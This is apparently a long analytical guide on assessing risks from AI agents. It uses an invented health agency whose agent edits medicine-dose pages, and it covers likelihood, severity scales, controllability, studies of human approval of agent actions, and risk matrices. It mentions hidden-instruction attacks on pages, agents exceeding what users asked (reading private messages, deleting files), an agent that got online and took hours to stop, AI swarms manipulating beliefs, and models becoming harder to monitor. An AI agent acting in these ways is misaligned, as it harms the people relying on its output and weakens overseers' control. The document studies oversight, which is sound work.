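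In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) want to keep using probabilities, but they accept much of the criticism. They agree that AI has little historical data, that a model doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, and that it may fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare the task to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". They propose estimating in wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, and recording the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate so that anyone who disagrees can point to the assumption they reject.

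The two positions are closer than they look. Gutfraind and Bier say that their strategies suit new applications with little data, and that probabilities may lead to cheaper safeguards as data accumulate. The two sides still disagree about whether a very rough estimate is better than none.

The agency's clean test is compatible with anything from zero to 104 errors a year, so if the team writes "between one and ten", it is using its own judgement to narrow the range. Whether the range needs narrowing depends on the decision. Checking all 1,040 dose changes would take a pharmacist about 173 hours a year. If the agency would spend that time to prevent even one wrong dose a year, it doesn't need to know whether the true number is three or 30.

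A pharmacist with only 80 hours has to choose between checking doses and checking warnings. The better choice depends on which kind of error is more common and more harmful, and a catalogue of strategies doesn't provide that information. Touzet and colleagues argue more generally that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs.

Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five set firm requirements for the events they consider unacceptable and use probabilities for the rest. They recommend the same for AI, but warn that firm guarantees are hard to give for a model whose workings nobody fully understands. For an agent, it is easier to give them for the software around the model, such as the permissions on the agent's account.

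The health agency's record could then look like this, with invented figures throughout:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Basis | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page gives a wrong dose, by accident | Zero to about 10 a year | 300 test edits to doses, with no errors | Future notices resemble the test notices |
| A page gives the daily total as a single dose | One in 24 years to 10 a year | Experts' ranges for two steps | The layout and the scan quality are unrelated |
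| A hidden instruction changes a page | No rate; assume that somebody tries | Tests of known attacks | New attacks work no better than known ones |
| The agent deletes a page | None while its account cannot delete | Permissions on the account | Nobody lends it an editor's login |

The second row is part of the first, so the team shouldn't add them together. If the organisation's risk matrix requires a likelihood category for every row, the team should mark the category for hidden instructions as an assumption. Otherwise, a manager who sees "unlikely" next to both an accident and an attack may think somebody measured both.

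## Grading how bad false or altered information is

A wrong dose and a wrong telephone number might be equally likely, but the wrong dose matters far more, so each hazard also needs a severity grade. Engineers wrote most severity scales for accidents that injure people or destroy property. False information does harm only when people act on it, so its severity depends on how many people see it, whether they believe it and what they are trying to decide.

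*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet. Following its advice, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. That injury is easy to grade afterwards, but an assessor working beforehand would have had to guess how many people ask about chloride and how many of them would start eating bromide.

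### Existing scales

US federal agencies grade their information under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. For each type of information, an agency asks how bad a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would be:

| Level | Overall effect | Effect on the agency's main work | Harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
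| Low | Limited | Noticeably less effective | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Significantly less effective | Significant, but not life-threatening |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Some of it stops | Death or life-threatening injury |

In one of its examples, NIST rates the integrity of public information on a web server as moderate. That rating is too low for a page of medicine doses if an overdose could kill a child. NIST's *Special Publication 800-60 Volume II*, which applies the levels to particular types of information, also rates public health information as moderate by default, but allows a high rating where a change could cause deaths. For many other types, the guide assumes that a changed web page would usually do limited damage to an agency's mission, an assumption that doesn't suit an agency whose mission is largely to publish web pages.

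FIPS 199 has two other drawbacks. It counts only *unauthorised* changes as a loss of integrity, which leaves out the guidance agent's authorised edits. The invented health agency can therefore use the levels but not the definition. FIPS 199 also gives a whole system the highest level of any information in it, which NIST calls the high-water mark. One dose page rated "high" would make the entire website "high". This helps the agency decide how well to protect the website, but not which of the 2,000 pages to check.

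Khlaaf adapts a scale from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, so that misleading people counts as harm in itself. *Catastrophic* covers death and permanent total disability. *Critical* includes manipulation, incitement and "consequential error to many individuals". *Major* covers an injury or a consequential error to a few people, and *minor* covers errors with no long-term harm. The scale fits information much better than the original, but it doesn't define "consequential error" or "many". If a wrong dose makes 30 children sick, one assessor could call it major and another critical.

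The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, considering severity and probability. These include risks to public health, elections and "civic discourse", and can come from misleading content that is legal. The law would not apply to the health agency and contains no scale, but the recitals in the Council of the European Union's text suggest asking how many people the harm could affect, whether it is irreversible, and how difficult it would be to restore the earlier situation.

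The platforms' own reports are not much use as a model. According to Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, the second set, from November 2025, showed no substantive progress in how platforms understand and address risks to civic discourse and elections. The Australian Government's *Risk assessment for use of AI* has five levels of consequence, from "insignificant" to "severe", but it doesn't define them and refers agencies to their existing frameworks, so two agencies could use the same word for very different harms.

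*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) rates AI agent failures by the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy, and whether anyone could detect the failure in time. The paper describes these ratings as illustrative rather than validated. Autonomy and detectability mostly affect whether harm happens, not how bad it is, so the health agency should rate them separately from severity.

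### A scale for information

The agency could build its own scale from four factors:

- *Reach* is how many times a day people read the false information.
- *Persistence* is how many days it stays in use.
- *Stakes* are what happens to a typical person who acts on it.
- *Reversibility* is how much of the harm a correction could still repair.

Reach times persistence gives the number of readings. Multiplying this by the share of readings that lead somebody to act gives the number of cases. The team can then look up the grade in a table, here with invented thresholds:

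| What happens to a typical person who acts | Under 100 cases | 100 to 999 cases | 1,000 cases or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience, such as a wasted trip | Minor | Minor | Moderate |
| Harm that passes, such as an upset stomach | Moderate | Major | Severe |
| Lasting injury or death | Severe | Severe | Severe |

Suppose the fever medicine page gives a dose that is slightly too high, enough to upset a child's stomach. People read the page 500 times a day, and it stays wrong for 90 days, which makes 45,000 readings. If 2% of them lead a parent to give the wrong dose, there are 900 cases, and the grade is major. (These figures are also invented.)

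The grade changes if the 2% is wrong:

| Share of readings that lead to action | Cases | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45 | Moderate |
| 2% | 900 | Major |
| 10% | 4,500 | Severe |

This share is the figure assessors are least likely to know. The web server counts how often the page was read, and the version history shows how long the wrong dose was online, but nobody records what parents did with the medicine. If a child vomits, the parents will probably blame the fever. DeVerna and colleagues describe the same difficulty with chatbots. A drug that harms someone generates an adverse-event report, but someone wrongly reassured by a chatbot may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) describes research on how AI errors affect people's behaviour as sparse, so the agency can't simply look up a typical value.

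The grade changes at 100 and 1,000 cases, which are about 0.22% and 2.2% of 45,000 readings, so the team only has to decide whether the true share is below, between or above those two percentages. At 2%, the page falls just short of severe, so the record should say "major, close to severe". To narrow the range, the agency could ask a sample of visitors whether they are about to give the medicine, or ask a poison centre how many callers mention the page.

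Grading by the typical case can also miss a rare and much worse one. If one in 1,000 children who get the wrong dose suffers lasting liver damage, the chance of at least one such injury is about 59% with 900 cases and about 4% with 45. The team should use the bottom row of the table for the 900 cases. It needs a rule for when to use that row, such as whenever at least one lasting injury is more likely than not.

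The number of readings also differs from the number of people affected. If the average parent checks the page three times, 45,000 readings come from 15,000 parents. But a nurse may read the page once and then advise 50 families.

Including persistence departs from NIST's guide, which bases the integrity level on the mission and the data, not on how long a change takes to detect. Without persistence, an error on a page that people read every day would get the same grade whether it lasted an hour or a year. But if the team assumes here that a pharmacist will spot the error within a day, and also credits the agent for early detection when rating controllability, it counts the pharmacist's check twice. The persistence figure should therefore be how long the error would last if nobody were looking for it.

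*Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. That sense covers even a wasted trip, so it is more useful to ask what a correction could still repair. If a page leaves out a booster vaccination, children who missed it can have it later, provided the clinics can contact their families. In such cases the agency could lower the grade by one step. It shouldn't do so for an overdose, because a correction doesn't help a child who has already swallowed it.

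The table also contains value judgements. It gives 1,000 upset stomachs the same grade as a death, and many people would object to that. Khlaaf's scale similarly ranks a consequential error affecting many people above an injury. Any scale that combines the number of people affected with the severity of harm requires such judgements, so the medical director should approve the thresholds before anyone uses them.

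### Harms that grading one page at a time misses

An agent can do a lot of damage through many small errors. Suppose the guidance agent gets 100 clinic addresses wrong in a year, and each error sends 40 people to the wrong place. Each error rates low, but together they cause 4,000 wasted trips, which rates moderate. Under NIST's high-water mark, the group would still rate low, because that is the highest rating of any single error. The agency can add a row to its record that rates the year's small errors as a group. That rating already reflects how often the errors occur, so combining it with their frequency would count frequency twice.

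Copies increase reach and persistence. About a third of US adults say they use AI for health information or advice, according to a survey that DeVerna and colleagues cite, and search engines now put AI summaries above their results. A parent who gets the wrong dose from a summary isn't counted in the agency's 500 daily readings. Suppose summaries and pharmacy software show the dose to another 500 people a day and keep showing it for 90 days after the agency corrects the page, for 180 days in all. That adds 500 × 180 = 90,000 readings. At 2% of readings, the total rises from 900 cases to 2,700, which raises the grade from major to severe.

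Some copies of false information may be impossible to correct. DeVerna and colleagues warn that attackers can publish false claims for language models to absorb in training. An honest mistake on an agency's official page could get into a model the same way, and the agency would be unable to remove it.

The calculation also grades lost provenance at zero, because the loss harms no reader until a manufacturer withdraws a notice. Suppose 40 pages relied on that notice, people read each page 500 times a day, and the missing links delay the corrections by ten days. That makes 200,000 readings and, at 2%, 4,000 cases. A false entry in the agent's log needs to be graded the same way, because its severity depends on the errors it hides.

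Loss of trust could affect more people than the original error. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, whose study of AI-related false claims appears below, cite earlier research in which people who felt disinformed were less likely to follow COVID-19 guidelines. Suppose readers follow the agency's correct advice 2,000 times a day across the whole website, and news of the wrong dose reduces that by 5%. In nine days, readers would ignore good advice 900 times, as often as they followed the bad advice in 90 days. Most of those 900 cases would probably cause no harm, and nobody knows whether 5% is realistic. But trust deserves its own row, particularly since it was one of the agency's five losses.

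*Industrialized Deception* (2026), a review of AI-generated misinformation, cites Ferrara's argument that checking information has become so expensive compared with generating it that trust no longer makes economic sense. That claim is too strong for a page of medicine doses, since a parent can ring a pharmacist for almost nothing. It is more plausible for records that few people have the skills or access to check.

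### The dispute over AI misinformation

Grades for lost trust or damage to civic discourse depend partly on how much harm false information from AI does to society, and researchers disagree about this. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections, because the large effects many predicted for 2024 did not appear and traditional sources of influence mattered more. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* attributes this to the difficulty of distribution, which is the main bottleneck for an influence campaign. AI makes false content cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute.

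Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that imitate human social behaviour, adapt, and could manipulate beliefs across populations. This partly answers the point about distribution, because thousands of agents that pass for independent people could both write and spread a claim, and make it look as though everyone agrees.

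There is little evidence so far on the main question, which is whether agents can do this cheaply. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), a paper on risks in Africa, finds that the components are emerging, including memory, adaptive planning and consistent personas, but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use. Schroeder and colleagues themselves say that the ultimate impact of swarms is not predetermined.

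The sceptics have the better evidence about 2024, but that evidence is two years old and reveals little about what swarms could do. Linzer and Harper (2025) agree in *Countdown to the Midterms* that AI did not cause the widespread catastrophe some had feared that year, but warn against mistaking this for stability. Experts' estimates differ widely in their comments in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists. One expected the extra harm from misinformation to have "a ceiling", while another thought a single viral post about a country's trade balance could lead to tariffs worth trillions of dollars.

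The most detailed recent evidence comes from Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*. They graded 112 fact checks that the charity Full Fact had published between January 2025 and March 2026 about claims possibly involving AI. In 46 they found a substantive potential for specific harms, such as riots, financial loss or damage to health. The other 66 had little or no such potential, for these reasons:

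| Why the claim had little or no potential for harm | Claims |
|---|---|
| It was only narrowly inaccurate | 17 |
| The topic was trivial | 19 |
| Too few people believed it | 24 |
| Those who believed it lacked the ability or the motive to act | 6 |

Most of the claims were harmless but a large minority were not, so both sides can find support in the study. However, it doesn't establish how large the harm is. Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking, so the harmful share of all AI falsehoods is probably lower than 41%. The grades also describe potential harm, not observed harm, and there were only 33 cases in which the fact-checkers stated without qualification that AI was involved.

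The reasons are more useful to an assessor than the totals. They show that a false claim does harm only if it is wrong in a way that matters, people believe it, and they can and want to act on it. A fake video from an unknown account often fails to meet one of these conditions, but a wrong dose on the health agency's website would usually meet them all. Parents visit the page because they have a sick child and intend to act, and they have good reason to trust it.

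The distribution bottleneck doesn't protect them either, because the agency already has an audience. Even if Simon and Altay are right about elections, the guidance agent's errors could be severe. Their argument would be much more reassuring for an agent that posts to a blog with almost no readers.

### Who decides what is false

For most of the agency's pages, the team can define "false" as "not supported by the notice in force". An editor can then check a page against the notice without settling any medical question. If someone thinks the notice itself is wrong, the pharmacist can raise it with the regulator, and the medical director decides what the page says in the meantime.

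Some claims have no definitive source to grade them against. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues use a common definition of misinformation, which judges whether a claim is false or misleading by the best public evidence *at the time*. A claim can therefore be judged reasonable in March and false in June, so the record should include the date of the judgement and the evidence behind it. If two medical bodies disagree about a vaccine, the hazard is a page that presents one view as settled.

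Political topics are harder still. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls the law's list of risks broad and ambiguous, and the platforms make the initial assessment of their own services. Outside checks have also been weak. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first annual report by the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, for summarising public information instead of examining it and declining to judge whether platforms comply.

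One of the law's recitals suggests testing assumptions with the people the risk affects most, which any assessor can do. The health agency could ask parents how they use the dose table, and ask the charity's translators which errors their readers would be least likely to notice.

People will still disagree, and averaging their grades would hide the reasons. A better record breaks the grade into its parts and shows where they differ. For the slightly high dose, it might look like this:

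| Question | Pharmacist | Web editor | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the page false? | Yes | Yes | They agree; it differs from the notice |
| What share of readings lead to action? | 3% | 0.2% | Survey visitors |
| What happens to a typical child? | An upset stomach | An upset stomach | They agree |
| What is the grade? | Severe (1,350 cases) | Moderate (90 cases) | Keep both until the survey is done |

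The whole disagreement here comes from one number that the agency can measure. If the survey puts the share at about 1%, both should change their grade to major. If they had disagreed about whether 1,000 upset stomachs are as bad as a death, a survey could not settle it. The medical director would have to choose, and the record should include the rejected view and the reasons for it.

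## Judging whether people can catch and undo the error

The team grades the severity of the error on the invented health agency's dose page as if nobody were looking for it. In practice a pharmacist might spot it within days, so the team also rates controllability, the chance of catching and undoing the error in time. Two established standards, one for cars and one for military equipment, already include controllability in their ratings, but both need adapting for AI agents.

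### Two standards that rate controllability

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, rates each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is the share of drivers or other road users who could avoid the harm. C1 means that at least 99% could, C2 that 90% to 99% could, and C3 that fewer than 90% could.

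Suppose a fault makes a car accelerate by itself in city traffic while people are crossing the road ahead. A pedestrian could die, so severity is S3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their driving time in such traffic, so exposure is E4. If about 95% of drivers would brake in time, controllability is C2. The standard's table gives this combination an *automotive safety integrity level* of C, on a scale from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous design and testing. The level would be D if fewer than 90% of drivers could brake in time, and B if 99% could.

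The three ratings leave out how often the fault occurs. The integrity level sets how much effort engineers should put into preventing it, which suits software because software faults lie in the design. The percentage of drivers who can avoid the harm is hard to establish. The standard notes that if 20 out of 20 test drivers avoid it, the test supports a figure of only about 85%. The same arithmetic applies to the agency's 300 clean test edits.

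MIL-STD-882E, the source of Khlaaf's severity scale, also grades software by how much authority it has and whether anyone has time to intervene:

| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no planned way to detect a problem and intervene in time |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or shows a warning that an operator must act on immediately |
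| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Gives commands that someone or something else must complete, with redundant, independent protection against each hazard |
| 4. Influential | Gives information that helps an operator decide, though no accident follows if the operator does nothing |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous equipment and gives no safety information |

The standard then combines the category with severity. If the worst outcome is catastrophic, software in categories 1 and 2 needs the most thorough analysis and testing, category 3 the next level down, and category 4 the level after that.

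The guidance agent controls no equipment, but by analogy it belongs in category 1 because it publishes pages and the agency has assigned nobody to check them. Holding each dose for a pharmacist's approval wouldn't be enough to move it to category 3. A person would then have to complete the command, as that category requires, but the category also requires redundant protection, which a single pharmacist doesn't provide.

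### Four questions for an agent

A driver feels the car surge forward, but nobody feels a wrong number on a web page. For an agent, the team has to ask about noticing separately:

1. Is the error visible to someone who looks?
2. Does someone look?
3. Is there time to act before the harm occurs?
4. Can anyone reverse the effect?

The answers depend heavily on what the agent is doing. The guidance agent can't send messages, so the last row of this table is a hypothetical case in which the agency lets it email new doses to nurses.

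| Action | Is the error visible? | Does someone look? | Is there time? | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a notice | Only in the log, if it records which version the agent opened | Rarely | Until the agent uses what it read | Yes, but a note in memory can carry the error into later runs |
| Drafting a page | Yes, if the screen shows the notice beside the draft | Yes, if someone has to approve it | Yes, while the draft waits | Yes, by deleting the draft |
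| Publishing a page | Only to someone who compares it with the notice | Only if the agency assigns someone | Until a reader acts on it | The page, yes; copies and swallowed doses, no |
| Sending an email | Only to someone who has the notice | The nurses do, but few will have the notice | None after sending | No; the agency can only send a correction |

A single "no" in any row can be enough to make an error uncontrollable. Even four answers of "mostly" can leave a low chance of correcting it, because all four conditions must hold. Suppose 90% of wrong doses are visible on the reviewer's screen, the reviewer examines half of those, there is still time to act in 80% of the examined cases, and a correction undoes the effect in half of those. The chance that all four go well is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 18%.

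*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), which proposes a way to measure human control over military agents while they operate, combines such figures differently. Its overall score is the lowest of six measures, one of which is how much an agent changes its behaviour when somebody corrects it. This method gives too high a score for steps that must all succeed, although Sahoo calls it conservative. The lowest of the agency's four figures is 50%, nearly three times the chance that all four steps go well.

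### What early detection is worth

Suppose the pharmacist finds the wrong dose after four days instead of 90. At 500 readings a day, readings fall from 45,000 to 2,000 and cases from 900 to 40. The team keeps the severity grade at major and records the reduction under controllability, as 96% of cases avoided. That would be C2 by the percentages in ISO 26262, although those are percentages of drivers and the agency is counting cases.

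This holds only if nobody has copied the page. Copies in pharmacy software and search summaries added another 500 readings a day to the severity estimate, and they change the result here too:

| When the pharmacist finds the error | Cases from the page | Cases from copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 90 days; copies stay wrong for 90 more | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| After 4 days; copies stay wrong for 90 more | 40 | 940 | 980 |
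| After 4 days; copies change the same day | 40 | 40 | 80 |

With the copies included, finding the error on day four avoids only 64% of the cases, which would be C3. Correcting the copies on the same day raises the figure to 97%.

The four days also apply only to errors that the pharmacist finds. If the pharmacist misses one wrong dose in five, and each missed dose stays up for 90 days, the average is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 900 = 212 cases per error, even without copies. Missing one in ten instead would reduce that average by 86 cases, while finding errors in two days instead of four would reduce it by 16, so the agency should worry more about missed errors than about the pharmacist's speed.

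### Stopping an agent and recalling its output

Discussions of control over AI often focus on switching it off. Developers are getting faster at this. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI employee acknowledged an alert about an agent within three minutes, but staff did not stop the run until about two and a half hours after the alert. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a new system that halts the output of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

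Those 35 seconds start when somebody decides to act, so they don't include the time it takes to notice the problem. For the guidance agent, noticing takes four days, during which the agent makes more than 100 other edits. Halting the agent then prevents the next bad edit, but it doesn't correct a wrong dose that a pharmacy's software copied on the first night. During a long halt, new notices also go unprocessed, so correct pages gradually go out of date.

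To recall information, the agency needs its list of who copies the pages, a way to reach them, and a way to check that their copies have changed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats consequences outside the system as a separate problem in agents' work, since restoring the system doesn't undo them, and suggests counting the effects that nobody recovered. The agency could measure its ability to recall information by making a harmless change to a page, such as a new revision date, and timing how long each copy takes to show it. If a copy still shows the old date after a month, the team shouldn't assume that a corrected dose would arrive any sooner.

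Since recalls are slow, it helps to limit how much can go wrong before somebody checks. Sahoo proposes an "irreversibility budget", in which each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the agent has to pause for human approval when the total reaches a set limit. If the agency scored each dose change at 0.1 and set the limit at 1, the agent would pause after every ten dose changes, which would be about twice a week. Sahoo illustrates the idea with an invented drone mission and has no data from real use. The budget would help the agency only if the person who restarts the agent examines those ten changes first.

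### How well people review agents

People who review a machine's work are prone to automation bias (relying too much on the machine). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. Many assessments still treat an agent as controllable because a person approves its actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which rely primarily on human evaluation. Several studies from 2026 have measured how well people review agents specifically.

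*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment. Claude Code is a programming agent that traditionally asks users to approve its commands. Users approve 97% of them, but most commands are safe, so this rate doesn't show how often users would catch a dangerous one. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor give a coding task to 1,053 paid testers and replace one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

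The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most of these prompts. Even so, the decline over a session matters for an agency whose agent makes 200 edits a week.

What the prompt shows makes a large difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send a file called report.csv to that auditor, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent had earlier filled the file with raw invoice data. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

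| What the prompt showed | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

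Reviewers who saw more information took longer but made fewer dangerous mistakes. The benefit of rearranging the information is uncertain, because the study was small and its range of plausible effects includes zero. With the best interface, people still approved almost a quarter of the bad actions, even though half the actions they reviewed were bad. A pharmacist who sees one wrong dose in a hundred has much less reason to be suspicious than they did.

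People without a software background did no better. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of those seven. Some of these approvals were harmless, since most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight. They let through 32% of the other six, sometimes allowing the assistant to read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet. Participants still reported feeling in control.

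Small errors in the finished work are probably the closest match to a wrong dose. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people supervised agents that operate a computer. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts at one task, five of ten at another and ten of twelve at a third. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. For a pharmacist, a generic check would be reading a page to see whether it "looks right", while a specific check would be comparing the dose with the notice.

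Reviewers who approve too much often have understandable reasons. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they gave up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

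Reviewers may also get less help from automated monitoring in future. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

An assessor who rates the guidance agent as controllable because "a pharmacist approves every edit" is assuming a catch rate close to 100%, but people caught between 14% and 76% of the bad actions in the experiments by Anthropic, Hossain and Yan. A pharmacist with the source notice on the screen might do much better, but none of the reviewers in those experiments fit that description.

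### Reviewing less and measuring the result

People may review badly because agents ask them about too many trivial things. Doshi and colleagues propose that software prompt users only when a decision could lead to an actual loss. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this explanation. Its users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual commands, so they clearly engage with some requests. But they may reject a plan just because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one.

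Yan's experiment is evidence against relying on fewer prompts alone. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group asked to approve every action, but they approved 67% of the prompts for actions nobody had requested, compared with 40% in the other group. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, so the groups weren't fully randomised, and the experiment can't show why this group was more lenient. The rules also covered only broad types of action, so people still had to tell requested spending from unrequested spending themselves.

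Selective review therefore needs a better screen as well as fewer changes to check. The agency could send the pharmacist only the dose changes, about 20 a week, which would cut review time from 33 hours a week to a little over three. The screen could show the old dose, the new dose and the matching line of the notice. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether anyone can undo the action, so here the screen would also list who copies the page and when.

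The agency should then measure how many errors the pharmacist catches. A direct test is to plant errors, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The agency could put 50 false doses into the pharmacist's queue over a year, with software that blocks any planted dose from publication even if the pharmacist approves it. Counting clicks or comments would not be an adequate substitute, because even a long exchange with an agent can consist of automatic correction requests, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out.

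If the pharmacist caught 45 of the 50, the catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. Of ten real wrong doses a year, one or two would probably get through. The catch rate without planted errors could be somewhat lower, because planting makes errors more common and a reviewer who finds errors regularly is likely to stay more alert. With ten real errors and 50 planted ones, about one item in 18 would be wrong, compared with one in 104 without planting.

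The agency should also count how many correct changes the pharmacist rejects. In Hossain's study, people using the best interface turned down 14% of the good actions. At that rate, the pharmacist would delay about 147 correct dose changes a year, including some that would lower a dose that had turned out to be dangerous.

A catch rate also holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. If the agency later adds warnings and translations to the queue, the pharmacist's 90% catch rate for 20 doses a week no longer applies, and somebody has to plant errors again to measure the new rate.

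## Combining the ratings and deciding what is acceptable

The invented health agency now has a likelihood, a severity and a controllability rating for each hazard. It still has to decide which hazards to deal with first and whether the guidance agent may run. Most organisations combine the ratings into a single score or level to decide this, but several common methods can rank a small risk above one many times larger.

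### Risk matrices and the hazard risk index

A risk matrix has a row for each severity category and a column for each likelihood category, and the cell where they meet gives the risk level. Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, lists the levels that MIL-STD-882E assigns:

| | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
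| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

Many companies also colour the cells. Green usually means that the risk is acceptable, yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible", and red means that the company must act, according to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary in the oil industry magazine JPT of a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel.

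There is little evidence that the levels match real harm. Leveson knew of no scientific evaluation of the matrix's accuracy, and Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Leveson also describes a naval vessel that went into service based on its official risk assessment, while an STPA study of it was ignored. Within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine, in a scenario that resembled one from the STPA study. This is an anecdote from the developer of a rival method, and the fault may have been in the list of scenarios, which a matrix can't correct, rather than in the matrix itself.

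Khlaaf uses the same grid for AI systems and calls the result a *hazard risk index*. Each cell holds a code from 1A to 4E instead of a level. Khlaaf describes the index as the product of probability and severity, but a number can't be multiplied by a letter, and the table doesn't show whether 1D is worse than 2B. The code does keep both ratings visible, since 2B means that the hazard is critical and probable. The assessor works out the code, adds safeguards, and repeats the process until no undesirable risk remains. Khlaaf codes the skin cancer hazard as 2B but treats the estimation of likelihood as outside the paper's scope, so there is no evidence that the code reflects how many cancers the program would miss.

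### The risk priority number

Teams that use FMEA often rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection score means that the failure is hard to notice. A wrong dose on the agency's website might get 9 × 4 × 8 = 288. A weekly check that lowered the detection score from 8 to 2 would reduce the result to 72, but it would not help parents who gave the dose before the check. Krisper (2021) makes this objection to the method in general in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*.

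Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) describe other odd effects of the multiplication in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. The thousand possible combinations give only 120 different results, and 24 of the combinations give 60. A failure with severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 3 scores 60, and so does one with severity 2, occurrence 10 and detection 3, although the first might kill someone and the second might be a nuisance. An extra point of severity counts for more in some rows than in others, raising 3 × 8 × 8 by 64 but 8 × 3 × 8 by only 24.

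Shebl and colleagues also compared scores with recorded events. Two hospital teams had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The researchers then searched three years of incident reports and found 22 relevant ones. Nine were of kinds the teams had not listed, including seven omitted doses. For the other 13, the teams' severity and probability scores did not correlate significantly with those in the incident reports. The study doesn't support relying on the scores, but it can't show that they are useless, because there were so few incidents and staff don't report everything.

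A team can check two of the three scores, occurrence and detection, against its own records. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* describes how a radiotherapy clinic can estimate both from data. The health agency could use its test edits to estimate occurrence and the planted errors to estimate detection.

### Scores made for agents

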